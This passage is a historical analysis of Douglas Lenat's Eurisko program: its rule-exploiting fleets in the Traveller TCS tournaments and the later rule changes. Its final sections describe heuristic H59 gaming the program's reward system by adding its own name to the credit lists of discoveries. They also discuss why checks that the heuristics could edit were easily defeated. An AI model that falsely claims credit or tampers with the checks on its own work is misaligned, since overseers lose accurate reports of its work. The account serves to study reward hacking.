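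High Guard's designers had expected bulk to be a drawback of asteroids, whose armour McKinney's text describes as "relatively inexpensive, although bulky". The bulk mattered little because a ton of rock cost almost nothing and the jump fuel could be carried outside. Asteroids also cannot refuel themselves, but this did not matter once seven other ships had met the refuelling requirement for the whole fleet.

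Armour did nothing against meson guns, the most dangerous weapons a Eurisko was likely to face, so the fleet relied on its numbers for protection. A meson gun could destroy only one ship per shot, and after the discount a Eurisko cost 10.4 billion credits, about a fifth as much as a typical opposing battleship.

### Missiles, and lasers that were never meant to hit

The published list gives each Eurisko V missile batteries, which in the standard notation means 29. Lenat writes that most of his ships had "50 or so" weapon batteries of all kinds. In *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, the player who rebuilt the ship tried both 29 missile batteries and 54, the number it would have with missiles in nearly every available turret:

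| | Published Eurisko | With 54 batteries | With 29 batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | 131 | 133 | 108 |
| Spare cargo space (tons) | 8 | 60 | 161 |
| List price (billion credits) | 13.03 | 12.92 | 12.80 |

All three comparisons support 54, and so does Lenat's own description. Lenat may have redefined the letter in a note that the magazine left out, as the player suggests. Other players in the thread found this unlikely, because published designs that redefine letters start with Z. If 54 is right, the 75 ships had 4,050 missile batteries in total.

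Ammunition was unlimited, so the batteries could fire for as long as the ship survived. The 6-point handicap meant to keep small weapons weak did not weaken nuclear missiles on the surface table. Against a ship with armour 4, every roll on that table came to 16 or less, well below the point at which armour stopped the damage. Most opponents had brought ships with low armour, and Lenat's fleet could fire thousands of shots at them each round.

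Each Eurisko carried one laser battery of factor 3 and one energy battery of factor 4 to exploit the rule that a hit on a ship's only battery of a type merely lowered its factor by one. Rancke-Madsen, another contributor to the 1995 discussion, adds that the defender chose which weapon took the hit. Lenat could therefore assign the first seven hits to these two batteries, which he did not need, before losing a missile battery.

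This protection was cheap. In the reconstruction, the two batteries cost about 5 million credits, or 0.7 million for each hit absorbed, while a missile battery cost 4.5 million and absorbed one hit. Across 75 ships, the unwanted weapons could absorb 525 hits for less than 0.05% of the fleet's budget.

The rule presumably existed so that a ship with only one gun of a kind would not lose it to the first hit. In practice, it rewarded designers for fitting guns they did not intend to use. According to Housman, designers were generally buying single batteries for this reason by early 1982. He may have been describing players who had copied Lenat, but the trick is simple enough that others could have found it themselves.

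### The crew trick that is missing from the list

Lenat reports that Eurisko also exploited a rule in High Guard that rounded a ship's crew down to a power of ten when it took a crew hit. It designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on them. Casualties were meant to make a ship less effective, but the first crew hit only reduced the number to 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

No ship in the published list is shown with this crew. The list gives 131 for the Eurisko, 170 for the Garter, 263 for the Queller, 19 for the Wasp, two for the Bee and a question mark for the Cisor. The trick could still work with the Eurisko's crew of 131 if the ship needed only 99 people, because one hit would also reduce that crew to 100. But the reconstructed Eurisko needs at least 108 people with 29 missile batteries and 133 with 54, so either version would be short of crew after one hit.

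Lenat's passage covers both years, and he may have had the 1982 fleet in mind. Eurisko could also have produced the crew trick in a design it later replaced. The trick is a loophole in the rules as Lenat describes them, but there is no evidence that it helped win the 1981 tournament.

### The lifeboat and its killer

The lifeboat was tiny, unarmoured and unarmed in the simulated battle that inspired it. Lenat describes the final version as a single "purely defensive" ship, but the published fleet has seven of them, the Wasps, each with armour 18 and a factor-9 missile battery, the highest factor in the fleet.

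The missile battery makes sense because a line without a working offensive weapon could not protect the reserve. An unarmed lifeboat might survive indefinitely, but the enemy could have gone past it and attacked the ships behind. A Wasp could hold the line alone with its one factor-9 battery, which would take nine weapon hits to disable because the ship had no other battery of that type. The published design therefore suits the job better than the one Lenat describes.

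Lenat also overstates how safe the Wasp was when he writes that no reasonable enemy ship could hit it. Players in collins355's thread agree that it was very hard to hit or damage, but they note that a particle accelerator in a spinal mount could destroy it easily. The lifeboat worked because hardly anyone brought that weapon. Housman also complains that a player had to aim a spinal mount at a fighter to kill it.

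The Quellers did have a large particle accelerator, and their agility of 0 and powerful computer also match Lenat's description of the lifeboat killer. But Lenat describes "a couple" of unarmoured ships armed only with a single accelerator, while the list has three, with armour 11 and another 66 small batteries of lasers, energy guns and missiles. No other entrant brought a lifeboat for them to attack, which left Lenat "a little disappointed".

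He does not mention the Cisors. In his account, Eurisko gradually gave up huge spinal weapons in favour of missiles, but these four ships each had a meson gun. They would have mattered most against a fleet like Lenat's own. In another forum thread, *Eurisko and TCS*, a player who worked through such a battle concluded that the missile ships would never finish each other off, because after about 65 rounds each side would be repairing damage as fast as it suffered it. Only the Cisors could destroy a Eurisko outright, so the battle would depend on which player used them better.

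### From 96 against 20 to 46 against 1

Lenat describes a typical battle against about 20 large ships. In the first exchange of fire, most of the enemy ships each destroyed one of his, about 15 in all, and his fleet destroyed five. That left him with 81 ships against 15. The second exchange left 70 against 11, and two more left 46 against 1. The fifth destroyed the last enemy ship.

Even in the first exchange, Eurisko's fleet lost less money than its enemy. It lost fifteen Euriskos, which cost about 156 billion credits after the discount, while the enemy lost five ships, which cost about 250 billion if each had taken a twentieth of the budget.

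We can check the later figures against the first by assuming that each side's ships remain as effective as they were at the start. Each enemy ship then destroys 0.75 of a ship per exchange. Only Lenat's 75 Euriskos are fighting, since he says the specialists could stay out of the line, and it takes 15 of them to destroy one enemy ship per exchange. After the first exchange, 60 Euriskos remain in the line, so they should destroy four ships in the second, which matches the reported figure.

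| After exchange | Lenat's account (his ships, enemy ships) | Constant kill rates |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 96, 20 | 96, 20 |
| 1 | 81, 15 | 81, 15 |
| 2 | 70, 11 | 70, 11 |
| 3 | Not given | 62, 8 |
| 4 | 46, 1 | 56, 5 |
| 5 | Enemy destroyed | 52, 3 |

The constant rates fit the second exchange almost perfectly, but by the fourth they predict five remaining enemy ships when there was actually one. Accumulated damage could explain this part of the difference. Missiles wore ships down gradually, so many of the 11 survivors may have been close to collapse and would then have been lost all at once.

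Lenat's own losses are harder to explain. He lost 24 ships in the third and fourth exchanges combined. Even if all 11 remaining enemy ships had survived both exchanges and each had destroyed one ship per exchange, he would have lost only 22. But the enemy had only one ship left by the end, and those still fighting had taken damage. To destroy 24 ships, they would have had to become much more effective as their numbers fell. Their lasers and energy guns could not have made up the difference, because these could not hurt a Eurisko.

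At least one of the figures is probably wrong. The constant rates predict 56, so Lenat might have written 46 by mistake, but nothing else supports that guess. He may also have reconstructed the battle from memory, or counted ships that had only withdrawn as lost.

It is also hard to call this the most common course of his battles at the tournament. Lenat reports that his second opponent did some calculations and resigned before a shot was fired. Later opponents resigned in the first or second round of combat, and the last surrendered without fighting. So at most one battle, presumably the first, can have gone through all five exchanges. The early figures might come from several battles, but the later ones can come from one at most, unless they came from Eurisko's simulations.

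If the early figures are right, the margin was also narrower than the totals suggest. With 67 Euriskos instead of 75, and the same kill rates, each side would have lost about 22 percent of its ships in every exchange, so neither would have gained an advantage. In Lenat's account, he had lost 50 of his 75 Euriskos by the end of the battle. The tournament's practice of restoring the winner's fleet was therefore also important, because with only 25 Euriskos he would have been in serious trouble against a second fleet of battleships.

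### The final: a threat of endless repair

Lenat's opponent in the final had a fleet much like his own, with heavy armour, low agility and few large weapons, so the usual advantages did not apply. Both fleets were hard to damage, and neither had many weapons that could destroy a ship outright. But the opponent had no very fast ships and nothing that could destroy one.

Before the battle, Lenat explained what he would do if he started to lose. He would leave only a lifeboat in the line and withdraw everything else into the reserve. The opponent could not hit the lifeboat, and could not attack the reserve while the lifeboat held the line. Lenat could then repair his fleet, bring it back and resume the battle, as often as he liked. If he was winning, he would let the battle continue to the end. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

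The rules let ships withdraw and repair so that damaged ones could get out of danger for a while. They set no limit on how often a fleet could do this, and they made no provision for a screen that could hold indefinitely. Players in *Eurisko and TCS* estimate that repairing a spinal meson gun of the Cisor's size would take about 43 rounds. That was far too slow to be useful in an ordinary battle, but a fleet behind a lifeboat that could not be hit could take as long as it needed.

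The opponent could also have repaired his ships during the pause, so a new start did not necessarily favour Lenat. Lenat's advantage was that he could call off a losing battle and the opponent could not. If Lenat had only a one-in-four chance of getting decisively ahead in each attempt, he would still have had a 94 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. This calculation is idealised, because repairs could not bring back destroyed ships. But two heavily armoured missile fleets would have destroyed few of each other's ships, so a fresh start was realistic for most of the fleet.

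No one tested the threat in play. Lenat's four meson guns might have won the battle without it, and an opponent with a few more hours and a supply of dice might have found a weakness. What he conceded to was an argument about the rules. (The organisers later banned repairs.)

Most of Lenat's battles took only a few minutes, while most others in the tournament took two to four hours. One player in collins355's thread, who had not been there, had heard that Lenat took half an hour just to launch his ships.

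### The runner-up and the other winners of 1981

According to *Note to Self*, the runner-up's fleet also consisted of many fairly small, heavily armoured ships and would have beaten the conventional fleets too, but it lacked the specialists. At least two entrants had therefore worked out that many armoured ships with missiles could beat 20 battleships. In *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, a player recalls a friend coming home and describing the winning fleet, and realising how simple the idea was once someone had pointed it out.

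The lifeboat was the less obvious discovery, and Lenat needed it in only one battle. Without it, he would have had to fight the final, where his Cisors might have given him the advantage. The main fleet had been enough to get both players that far.

Lenat writes that the win made Eurisko the top-ranking player in the United States, but the year's two other national TCS events had different winners. According to *Note to Self*, Martin Misciagna won in New Jersey and Mike Moline won in Wisconsin, both with conventional fleets that Lenat's would probably have beaten. That is plausible given how conventional fleets fared in San Mateo, but the three winners never played each other.

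It is also uncertain how conventional those fleets were. Housman, who helped run the tournaments, wrote a few months later that "Rocks" had won them in 1981 and that the nuclear missile was the best weapon. He did not limit this to Origins, so if he was right about the other events, Misciagna or Moline may also have found the advantages of asteroids and missiles. But if *Note to Self* is right, conventional fleets could still win a national tournament that summer when nobody entered a better fleet.

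## 1982: new rules, a second win and withdrawal

Housman ended 1981 convinced that asteroids and nuclear missiles had too great an advantage in TCS, and he drafted fifteen proposals for changing the rules. A copy of the draft with a file date of 4 February 1982 survives in a Stanford computer directory labelled with AM's name and Lenat's initials. Two readers, identified only as BE and THS, added comments in square brackets. BE had discussed the rules with Housman and refers to "one of our conversations".

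Lenat later wrote that the organisers changed the rules to remove the oddities Eurisko had found. But Housman never mentions Lenat or a computer, and some of his complaints, such as those about robot pilots and unclear fuel rules, have nothing to do with the winning fleet.

### What Housman proposed

Housman called missiles easily the greatest problem in the game. He wanted each three-launcher turret to hold 30 missiles, enough for ten turns, with extra missiles stored at 30 to the ton. This was a mild limit. A ship could have one turret per hundred tons, so even if every turret fired missiles, ammunition for ten more turns would take up only 1 percent of the ship. Lenat's typical battle in 1981 lasted five exchanges, so he would not have needed the extra missiles. But the limit would have ended the longest deadlocks, because supplying every turret for 550 turns would take up 54 percent of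 the ship.

The proposal to abolish repairs during tournament battles threatened Lenat's methods much more directly. His opponent in the 1981 final had surrendered because Lenat could repair his fleet behind a lifeboat as often as he liked. Housman also proposed "strafing" runs, in which ships with an agility advantage of 2 over the enemy fleet could pass its line and attack the reserve, so the lifeboat would no longer have protected the ships behind it.

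Housman wanted a throw of 12 always to hit a fighter, so that no fighter would be completely safe. BE suggested a milder rule for all ships, in which a 12 earned a second throw with 6 added. Suppose a shot needs 14, which is impossible with two dice. Under BE's rule the attacker would have to throw a 12 and then at least an 8, which happens about once in 86 attempts. At that rate, if the 1981 fleet had 4,050 missile batteries, they would score about 47 hits in a round.

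The two men suggested a similar second throw for damage, with 6 taken off the target's armour, whenever the first throw was a 2. This would have made less difference, raising the chance that a laser hit had any effect on a ship with armour 18 from zero to about 1 in 430.

Two other proposals concerned how weapons took damage. Under the first, a hit would destroy a turret battery outright, except on ships under 500 tons, so the unwanted laser and energy batteries on each Eurisko would have absorbed two hits instead of seven. The second would make spinal mounts tougher, because Housman thought they lost their strength too quickly for their price. He proposed that a ship's spinal mount should take only one weapon hit in twenty, beginning with the eleventh. THS had expected the choice of hits to be random, and warned that a fixed sequence could cause disputes when players worked out large numbers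 of shots statistically.

To shorten games, Housman suggested a limit of 30 minutes per turn and a way to score unfinished battles: the side whose losses were worth a smaller percentage of its fleet's original cost would win. BE recalled also discussing a limit of 30 turns, though a battle could still have lasted 15 hours under both limits.

Housman did not try to ban drop tanks, but he wanted every fleet to include tugs to handle them. In his example, a 500-ton tug with the fastest drive can move 2,500 tons of tanks at the minimum acceleration. At that ratio, the 1981 fleet would have needed about 102,000 tons of tugs for its roughly 510,000 tons of tanks. The pilot limit left room for only four more ships, so each tug would have had to be more than twice the size of a Eurisko. Housman still seems to have accepted the tanks as a way of meeting the jump requirement. According to BE, he said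 a ship would qualify if it could make the required jump while dropping its tanks and at least jump-1 while keeping them. The published Eurisko has a jump rating of 3 with its tank attached, so it would have passed.

### Which rules changed

Housman had tested his proposals in consolation rounds, outside the main competition, and planned to keep using them there in 1982. They would enter regulation play only if officially adopted. The draft is therefore good evidence of what one organiser wanted, but not of the rules Lenat won under.

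Lenat confirms one change, the ban on repairs, which he says made the value of the unhittable ship "negligible". For most of the other proposals there is no direct evidence either way:

| Feature of play in 1981 | Housman's proposal | Evidence from the 1982 main event |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs behind a lifeboat | No repairs | Adopted, according to Lenat |
| Ships that were impossible to hit | A 12 always hits a fighter | None |
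| Unlimited missiles | Ten turns' supply, plus magazines | None |
| Single batteries that absorbed damage | One hit destroys a turret battery | None |
| Fragile spinal mounts | One weapon hit in 20 affects them | Large weapons became cheaper, according to Lenat |
| Drop tanks | Tugs required | Tanks stayed legal; nothing about tugs |
| Battles without a result | Time limit and scoring by losses | None |

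Lenat says that the changes nullified most of the fleet's unusual features, so the organisers probably adopted more than the repair ban. He also says that the changes made large weapons "much cheaper", which is harder to reconcile with the draft, because Housman wanted to make spinal mounts last longer and did not propose lowering their price.

The higher technology level may be the explanation. The TCS book had already set a maximum of 13 for 1982, and a player in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* notes that power became much cheaper at that level, which reduced the cost of agility and spinal mounts. If this is what Lenat meant, one of the most important changes he faced was already scheduled and not a response to his win.

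### A fast fleet without armour

The second tournament took place over the Fourth of July weekend at the University of Maryland in Baltimore. It was again a six-round knockout, and Lenat won it with a completely different fleet.

No list of that fleet has turned up, though the writer of *Note to Self* and the player petedavies both looked for one. The index by Designers & Dragons shows no winners' list in the publisher's magazine after the one for 1981, although issues 14 and 15 contained Kevin Connolly's articles on squadron design. Almost everything known about the fleet comes from one paragraph in Lenat's 1983 article.

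In that paragraph, Lenat writes that most of the ships were very fast and completely unarmoured. Experienced players jeered because the ships had no armour and the fleet "still had no large weapons", although these had become cheaper. He does not give the ships' number, size or weapons. *Note to Self* adds that the fleet was again numerous, and its writer describes light fighters in a comment. This is plausible but has no source.

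Lenat's description of the weapons may not be exact either. His word "still" implies that the 1981 fleet had no large weapons, but seven of its ships had spinal mounts. The 1982 fleet could therefore also have had a few large guns.

Lenat does not explain why speed worked better than armour in 1982, but the rules suggest some reasons. A Traveller player in a forum discussion describes agility and armour as the two main defences and says that a ship could not have both at level 12. Cheaper power at level 13 made agility better value. Cheaper spinal mounts would also have encouraged opponents to bring meson guns, which ignored armour but could still miss an agile target.

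Lenat also had to expect copies of his own fleet, since other players had been able to study the published ship list for months. A copy would have fired thousands of small missile batteries, which hit slow ships easily but fast ones only with great difficulty, as the original lifeboat had shown in Eurisko's simulations. The main ships of 1982, as Lenat describes them, sound much like that lifeboat with better weapons. He does not make this connection, so it is only a guess, but it would explain how the program could switch so quickly from slow ships to fast ones.

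The guess is less plausible if the organisers adopted Housman's rule that a 12 always hit a fighter. Four thousand batteries would then score about 111 hits a round on even the fastest fighters, and nearly every hit that got past the active defences would damage an unarmoured fighter. Either the main event did not use that rule, or Lenat's opponents did not bring enough missiles to exploit it.

In *Eurisko and TCS*, petedavies suggests that the fleet used its speed to choose the range and then fought at short range with masses of lasers and energy weapons. He calls this theory highly speculative, and a strong objection is that copies of Lenat's armoured asteroids would have been immune to those weapons. Small missile batteries remain the more likely choice. Fast missile ships were not new in 1982, since Housman had already noticed small missile ships that constantly dodged at full power.

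### What carried over, and the second final

Lenat writes that the 1982 rules made many of Eurisko's best designs and design rules from 1981 "illegal or useless", but that most of its general heuristics about the game remained valid. He does not say which designs became illegal. An asteroid fleet may have been outclassed rather than illegal, since a player claims in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* that the 1982 rules did not forbid large numbers of asteroids.

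The advice to include a lifeboat lost most of its value once ships could no longer be repaired, and the winning fleet now did the opposite of the rule that more armour is better. But the heuristic against buying many weapons that cannot hit at one of the ranges would still have applied after any rule change that left the ranges alone.

The only heuristic Lenat names as having carried over is "nearly extreme". He says it quickly led Eurisko to a ship with practically no defence, and that this ship filled a key role in the final fleet. This is some evidence that the program had learned something reusable, but it is a single example of a vague rule. The rule also fits the rest of the fleet poorly, because it would have recommended a little armour rather than none.

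The nearly defenceless ships also decided the final, where the opponent again resigned without firing a shot, this time because of a ship built for attack. Lenat does not describe its weapon or explain why it was so threatening. It sounds like the lifeboat hunter of 1981, which had a huge gun and could not survive against normal ships. But if he meant literally that the fleet had no large weapons, it must have been a different design. Lenat gives only the result of the 1982 final, whereas his account of the 1981 final includes his argument to the opponent, which anyone with the rules can check.

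### Did the fleet destroy its own ships?

Traveller players often repeat another claim about 1982, that the fleet destroyed its own damaged ships so that they would not slow down the rest, but the accounts closest to the event do not support it. Lenat does not mention it in his 1983 article, although it would have been a more striking example of exploiting the rules than the crew trick he describes there. Johnson, who interviewed Lenat, does not mention it either. K. Eric Drexler also leaves it out of the passage in *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book on nanotechnology, that started the mailing-list discussion among Munn and colleagues.

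In *Eurisko and TCS*, one player states that the practice is "on record" but does not say where. He assumes the story is true and argues that the tournament must have had special rules, because no published rule rewarded the practice. The accounts that petedavies had collected by then were Lenat's article, Johnson's and a 2009 article by the journalist Malcolm Gladwell. The story is not in the first two, so the earliest likely source among them is Gladwell's article, published 27 years after the tournament. An earlier source may exist.

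The trick could have worked under a rule about fleet agility. As petedavies points out, a more agile fleet had a better chance of choosing the range each round. If a fleet was only as agile as its least agile ship, which the story assumes, one damaged ship could remove this advantage. Suppose every ship has agility 6 and a hit reduces one to 3. The whole fleet then counts as agility 3 until that ship is gone. Under Housman's strafing proposal, the loss would be worse, because enemy ships with agility 5 could attack the reserve.

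But Housman also proposed easier ways to remove a slow ship. A player could abandon it or withdraw it to a safe area four turns behind the lines, though enemy particle accelerators could fire at it on the way. BE understood that fleet agility would count only ships in the battle and reserve lines or on strafing runs. On that reading, a damaged ship in the safe area would not have slowed the fleet, so its owner would have had no need to destroy it.

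Destroying or abandoning one's own ship also counted against a player's score. Housman writes that abandoned ships "do not count for victory conditions", but his scoring procedure counts each one as a loss at its full original value. A damaged ship that still worked counted as a loss only for the value of its damage. In what appears to be the table for manoeuvre drives, a drive reduced from 6 to 3 keeps 40 percent of its value. Destroying a slow ship would have made sense for a player who expected to win outright, but it could have lost a battle that ended at the time limit.

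The claim is therefore possible under rules like these, but no evidence from the time shows that Lenat's fleet did it or that the main tournament used the strafing rule. It cannot have happened in the final, because nobody fired.

### A week's notice or five months

Lenat recalled that the final rules came only about a week before the tournament. He told Johnson that in the first year, a week would not have been long enough for the program to find a winning fleet. He made the short notice part of his case that Eurisko had learned something general.

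Housman's draft had been in Lenat's directory for 150 days by 4 July, so Lenat probably knew much earlier what kinds of changes the organisers were considering. This does not contradict what he said, because the draft was not the final text. With the draft and the technology level, which had been in print since the TCS book came out, he could have had Eurisko design fleets for battles without repairs, or with tougher spinal mounts, long before the announcement.

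There is no direct evidence that he did so. In his 1983 article, Lenat says only that Eurisko began looking for a new fleet when the 1982 rules were announced, and he gives no date. But earlier work is likely, because the 800 hours of computing between his two published totals would hardly have fitted into one week. The draft shows that he had something useful to run during the spring.

This weakens the case for quick learning but does not refute it. If Eurisko found a winning fleet in a week, it must have relied heavily on what it already knew, but if it had five months to try likely versions of the rules, it could have found much of the fleet by ordinary search. A dated log of the simulations would settle the question, but Lenat did not publish one.

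In the draft's comments, BE offered replacement wording for some of the rules, so at least one person whose notes ended up in Lenat's files was helping an organiser revise them. BE may have been a colleague of Lenat's or another player. It is also unknown how many other entrants saw the draft.

### The 1983 rules and Lenat's withdrawal

Lenat at first expected to compete again. In his 1983 article, revised in October 1982, he writes that the next rules would eliminate drop tanks and make other changes requiring a complete redesign. "We look forward to the new challenge," he adds. The technology level was also due to rise again, to 14, under the schedule in the TCS book.

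The official ban on drop tanks may have been narrower than Lenat expected. Tom R, writing on a Traveller mailing list, quotes a correction to the TCS book that prohibits fleets from relying on drop tanks "to meet the required jump parameter". That wording would still have allowed a fleet to use the tanks for other purposes. He found no such rule in the corresponding pages of his own copy, which supports the view that Lenat's use of the tanks in 1981 was legal. Under the correction, the Eurisko class could not have entered, because its hull had no room for the jump fuel.

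Lenat never entered under the new rules. He told Johnson that after the second win the organisers were "very unhappy" and "basically asked us not to compete again". They said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983. Lenat did not want that, so he withdrew. His optimistic remark about the next contest suggests that the request came after he had revised the article. Drexler places the request in 1983, in the passage that Munn and colleagues quote.

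Lenat is the only known witness to the threat. Drexler gives the same conditions as Johnson but does not add an independent account, and no statement from the organisers is known. The story fits Lenat's earlier report that his first win chagrined the tournament directors, but it is uncertain whether the threat was a formal decision by Game Designers' Workshop or a remark from one frustrated organiser.

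Some players later assumed that Lenat's wins had ended the tournaments anyway. Upton, a member of the 1995 mailing list, thought the wins were the reason they had "stopped so soon" when he first read Drexler's account. But a participant in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* describes later years in which players gave up drop tanks and kept winning with similar design principles. If he is right, the format and some of the ideas behind Lenat's first fleet remained in use after Lenat withdrew.

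## The heuristic that credited itself

Lenat's fleets won by exploiting Traveller's rules, but H59, a heuristic that Eurisko produced, exploited the program's own system for rewarding useful heuristics. Lenat describes H59 in one paragraph of his 1983 article, where he discusses the program's work on heuristics rather than the fleet game. He does not explain how the program calculated the reward, but logs of its runs in March 1981 show part of the mechanism. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the programmer White_Flame recounts finding Lenat's Eurisko files in 2023 in a public archive of Stanford computer files, where a password had protected them until Lenat's death.

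### Sharing credit for a discovery

A discovery program has to choose which of its heuristics to run, so a heuristic's Worth must depend on its results. But a result usually has several causes. One heuristic may suggest a topic, another may select the experiment, and a third may detect the pattern. If only the third got credit, the program would eventually run the first two too rarely, even though the result depended on them. AI researchers call the problem of how to divide the credit the credit assignment problem.

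Eurisko tracked credit by keeping lists of names. In a log that Lenat (1981) saved on 20 March, tasks carry a CreditTo label followed by the names of the heuristics responsible. One of them, H1, recommended making narrower versions of any action that only occasionally gave good results. H1 itself only occasionally gave good results, so it proposed a task to specialise H1. Another heuristic, H5, then chose parts of H1 to change, and the tasks that followed credit both H5 and H1. Units also had a Creditors slot, which listed the heuristics that had helped to create them.

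The credit lists did not always include every heuristic that had helped. Early in the same run, H7 proposed finding examples of perfect squares, but the program got stuck because it had no record of squaring any numbers. H10 proposed squaring some, which produced 200 results, and the program then returned to the first task and found 200 perfect squares. In the log, H10 is on the credit list for squaring numbers, but only H7 is on the list for finding perfect squares, even though that task could not have succeeded without H10.

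Being listed as a creditor could also be a disadvantage. H2, summarised in the log as "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage", checked the creditors of newly created units for any that the program had applied repeatedly without producing anything that was ever used. If such a creditor's Worth was 175 or less, H2 deleted it after other heuristics had learned what they could from its failure.

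Lenat publishes no formula for converting credit into Worth. He says that very general methods, such as hill climbing, had low Worth because few had ever produced anything useful, and that he rewarded some heuristics by hand. The log shows more clearly how the program used Worth. When H1 proposed a task, it set the task's priority to the average of its own Worth and that of the concept to be worked on. The program therefore spent more time on the proposals of a heuristic with high Worth, and on attempts to improve that heuristic.

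### A score of 999

H59 quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum and far above the usual level. H2 had 700 in the log of 20 March, and H1 had 711 in another log that Lenat (1981) saved four days later. Lenat and his colleagues examined H59 "quite excitedly" but could not see what made it so good. They then watched it run and discovered that whenever the program made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

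They could not tell this from reading the heuristic, perhaps because other heuristics also contained their own names. In the log, H1's code includes its own name in the instruction that labelled its proposals for credit. If this was common, a line in which H59 entered its own name would have looked normal. The fault was that H59 had done nothing to earn the credit, which is much easier to see by watching when the line runs.

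Lenat does not name the slot that H59 changed. Johnson calls it MyCreator, but Creditors fits Lenat's description better, because Creditors could hold several names and H59 listed itself as only "one of the discoverers".

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented, since Lenat gives none. Suppose three useful rules, A, B and C, each start with a Worth of 500. Together they produce 100 conjectures, each made by a single rule, and 30 of these are valuable. A rule gains 10 points for each valuable conjecture that lists it as a discoverer and loses 5 for each poor one. A fourth rule, Z, makes no conjectures but adds its name to all the valuable ones.

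| Rule | Valuable conjectures | Poor conjectures | Final Worth | Final Worth if discoverers split the 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 20 | 520 | 460 |
| B | 10 | 15 | 525 | 475 |
| C | 8 | 35 | 405 | 365 |
| Z | 30 (added its name) | 0 | 800 | 650 |

Z wins easily because it collects credit for every other rule's successes and never appears on a failure. A rule that makes real discoveries risks being credited with failures, because nobody knows in advance which conjectures will turn out well. Z adds its name only after the program has valued a conjecture. A rule like H2 would not have removed Z, because H2 deleted only creditors with a Worth of 175 or less, and Z's Worth never falls.

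In the last column, the discoverers of each valuable conjecture share 10 points. Z rises more slowly, but half of what the real discoverers would have earned goes to Z. A and B lose some Worth, though they would have gained some without Z. Z would reach 1000 after 50 valuable conjectures under the first system and after 100 under the second.

Lenat does not report that H59 harmed the program's other work, but its false score could have done so. If H1, with a Worth of about 703, had proposed making variants of H59, the task would have had a priority of 851, higher than any of the first 118 tasks in the log of 20 March. Eurisko would then have put off useful work to make variants of a useless rule.

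### Dating H59

Lenat gives no date for H59, but he calls it one of the first heuristics that Eurisko synthesised, and it cannot be later than October 1982, when he revised the article. If he numbered heuristics in order, H59 came before H61, H62 and H63, which he wrote to decide when a simulated battle was over. The fleet search needed those three, so they probably date from around June 1981.

The log of 20 March may give an earliest date for H59. In its first 118 tasks, the program worked through twelve numbered heuristics, H1 to H12, and one called HAvoid. If H12 was the highest number in use at the time, H59 was created between late March and June. Lenat also writes that he and two colleagues had condensed AM's 243 heuristics into about fifty for Eurisko. If hand-written rules like these took roughly the first fifty numbers, H59 could well have been among the first heuristics that the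 program made.

This reasoning has several problems. In the March logs, the program named its new heuristics after their parents, as in H1-1 and H1-2, so Lenat may have given H59 its number later, perhaps when he decided to study it. The start-up message in the logs is dated February 1981, which suggests a recent rewrite, and he may have restarted the numbering then. Lenat also claimed that Eurisko had produced over 300 heuristics about heuristics by April 1981. If H59 was really one of the first, it was probably older than the March logs. The spring of 1981 is still the best guess, but the numbers do not prove it.

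Even if the guess is right, it is unclear whether Lenat had fixed the problem before the fleet search began in June, because he does not date the fix either.

### Why the safeguard had to be out of reach

Lenat found it "particularly difficult" to prevent this kind of fault. Eurisko's heuristics had full access to its code, including the code of any check he might add to stop them from signing conjectures they had not helped make.

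A heuristic could have disabled the check by accident. In the log of 24 March, H5 applied only if the agenda held at most seven tasks for the same slot of the same unit, which kept it from flooding the agenda. While making a variant of H5, the program replaced "at least" with "equal to" in the code for this condition, so the variant applied only when there were exactly seven such tasks. An equally small change could have made a check on credit useless. Any heuristic that benefited would then have gained Worth, and nothing would have led the program to repair the damage. A second check to guard the first would have been just as vulnerable.

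Lenat presents this as a problem with any safeguard he might have tried, and does not describe a heuristic that broke one. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that no heuristic could change.

He does not list what this code contained, but protecting only the calculation of Worth would not have stopped H59, which left the calculation alone and changed the list of names that went into it. The protected code must therefore have controlled what could add a name to the list, or checked each name against a record of which heuristics had run. That record would have needed protection too.

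Eurisko could still edit its heuristics about heuristics, which Lenat calls metarules, since these remained ordinary units separate from the protected meta-level. Protecting the meta-level code was in principle a retreat from his plan for a program that could improve every part of itself, but it probably made little practical difference, because Eurisko's attempts to rewrite its control code had only ever produced bugs.

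### Undeserved credit without tampering

Even if protected code stops a heuristic from forging a record, an accurate record can still credit a heuristic that contributed little. If the protected code lists every heuristic that ran during a successful task, a heuristic that does something trivial during every task would get credit for all the program's successes. Unlike H59, it would also appear on the failures, so the penalty for failure would have to be large enough to offset the undeserved credit.

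Repetition can also inflate a score. On 20 March, the program gave the task of squaring numbers a priority of 824 for a single reason, which was that another task had got stuck without the results. On 24 March, the same reason appears twice, word for word, and the priority is 924. The stuck task had a priority of 825 on both days, so the repeated reason probably accounts for the extra 100 points. Later in the second log, a proposal to specialise H5 reached the maximum of 1000 based on "Conjec-2 and 15 other reasons". The program had just printed six identically worded conjectures, numbered 2 to 7, in support of it.

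These are priorities of tasks, not the Worth of heuristics, but they show that a score could be high without tampering, because the program counted the same argument several times. If it had rewarded heuristics in a similar way for each new conjecture, a heuristic that kept making the same conjecture could have outscored one that made a single important discovery.

A heuristic's high Worth could also help raise it further. When H1 made a conjecture, half of the conjecture's initial Worth came from the average of H1's Worth and that of the concept involved. If the program used plain averages, an extra 100 points for H1 would have added 25 to each of its conjectures. If valuable conjectures in turn raised the Worth of the heuristics that made them, this feedback would have occurred even in protected code.

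Human inspection was a second safeguard, and it was how Lenat caught H59, but he noticed the rule because its score was so high. In the invented example, suppose Z's name had been on only six of the 30 valuable conjectures. Under the first system its Worth would have been 560, still higher than that of any useful rule but not high enough to look suspicious. Lenat might have rewarded such a rule in the morning, because its record would have looked slightly better than average.

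### The rule against machine-made rules

Lenat calls a second fault "even stranger". Eurisko ran what he describes as a daring but ill-advised experiment, in which it produced a heuristic to the effect that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and that it should delete them. Eurisko happened to choose this heuristic, which was itself machine-made, as one of the first to delete, and that ended the problem.

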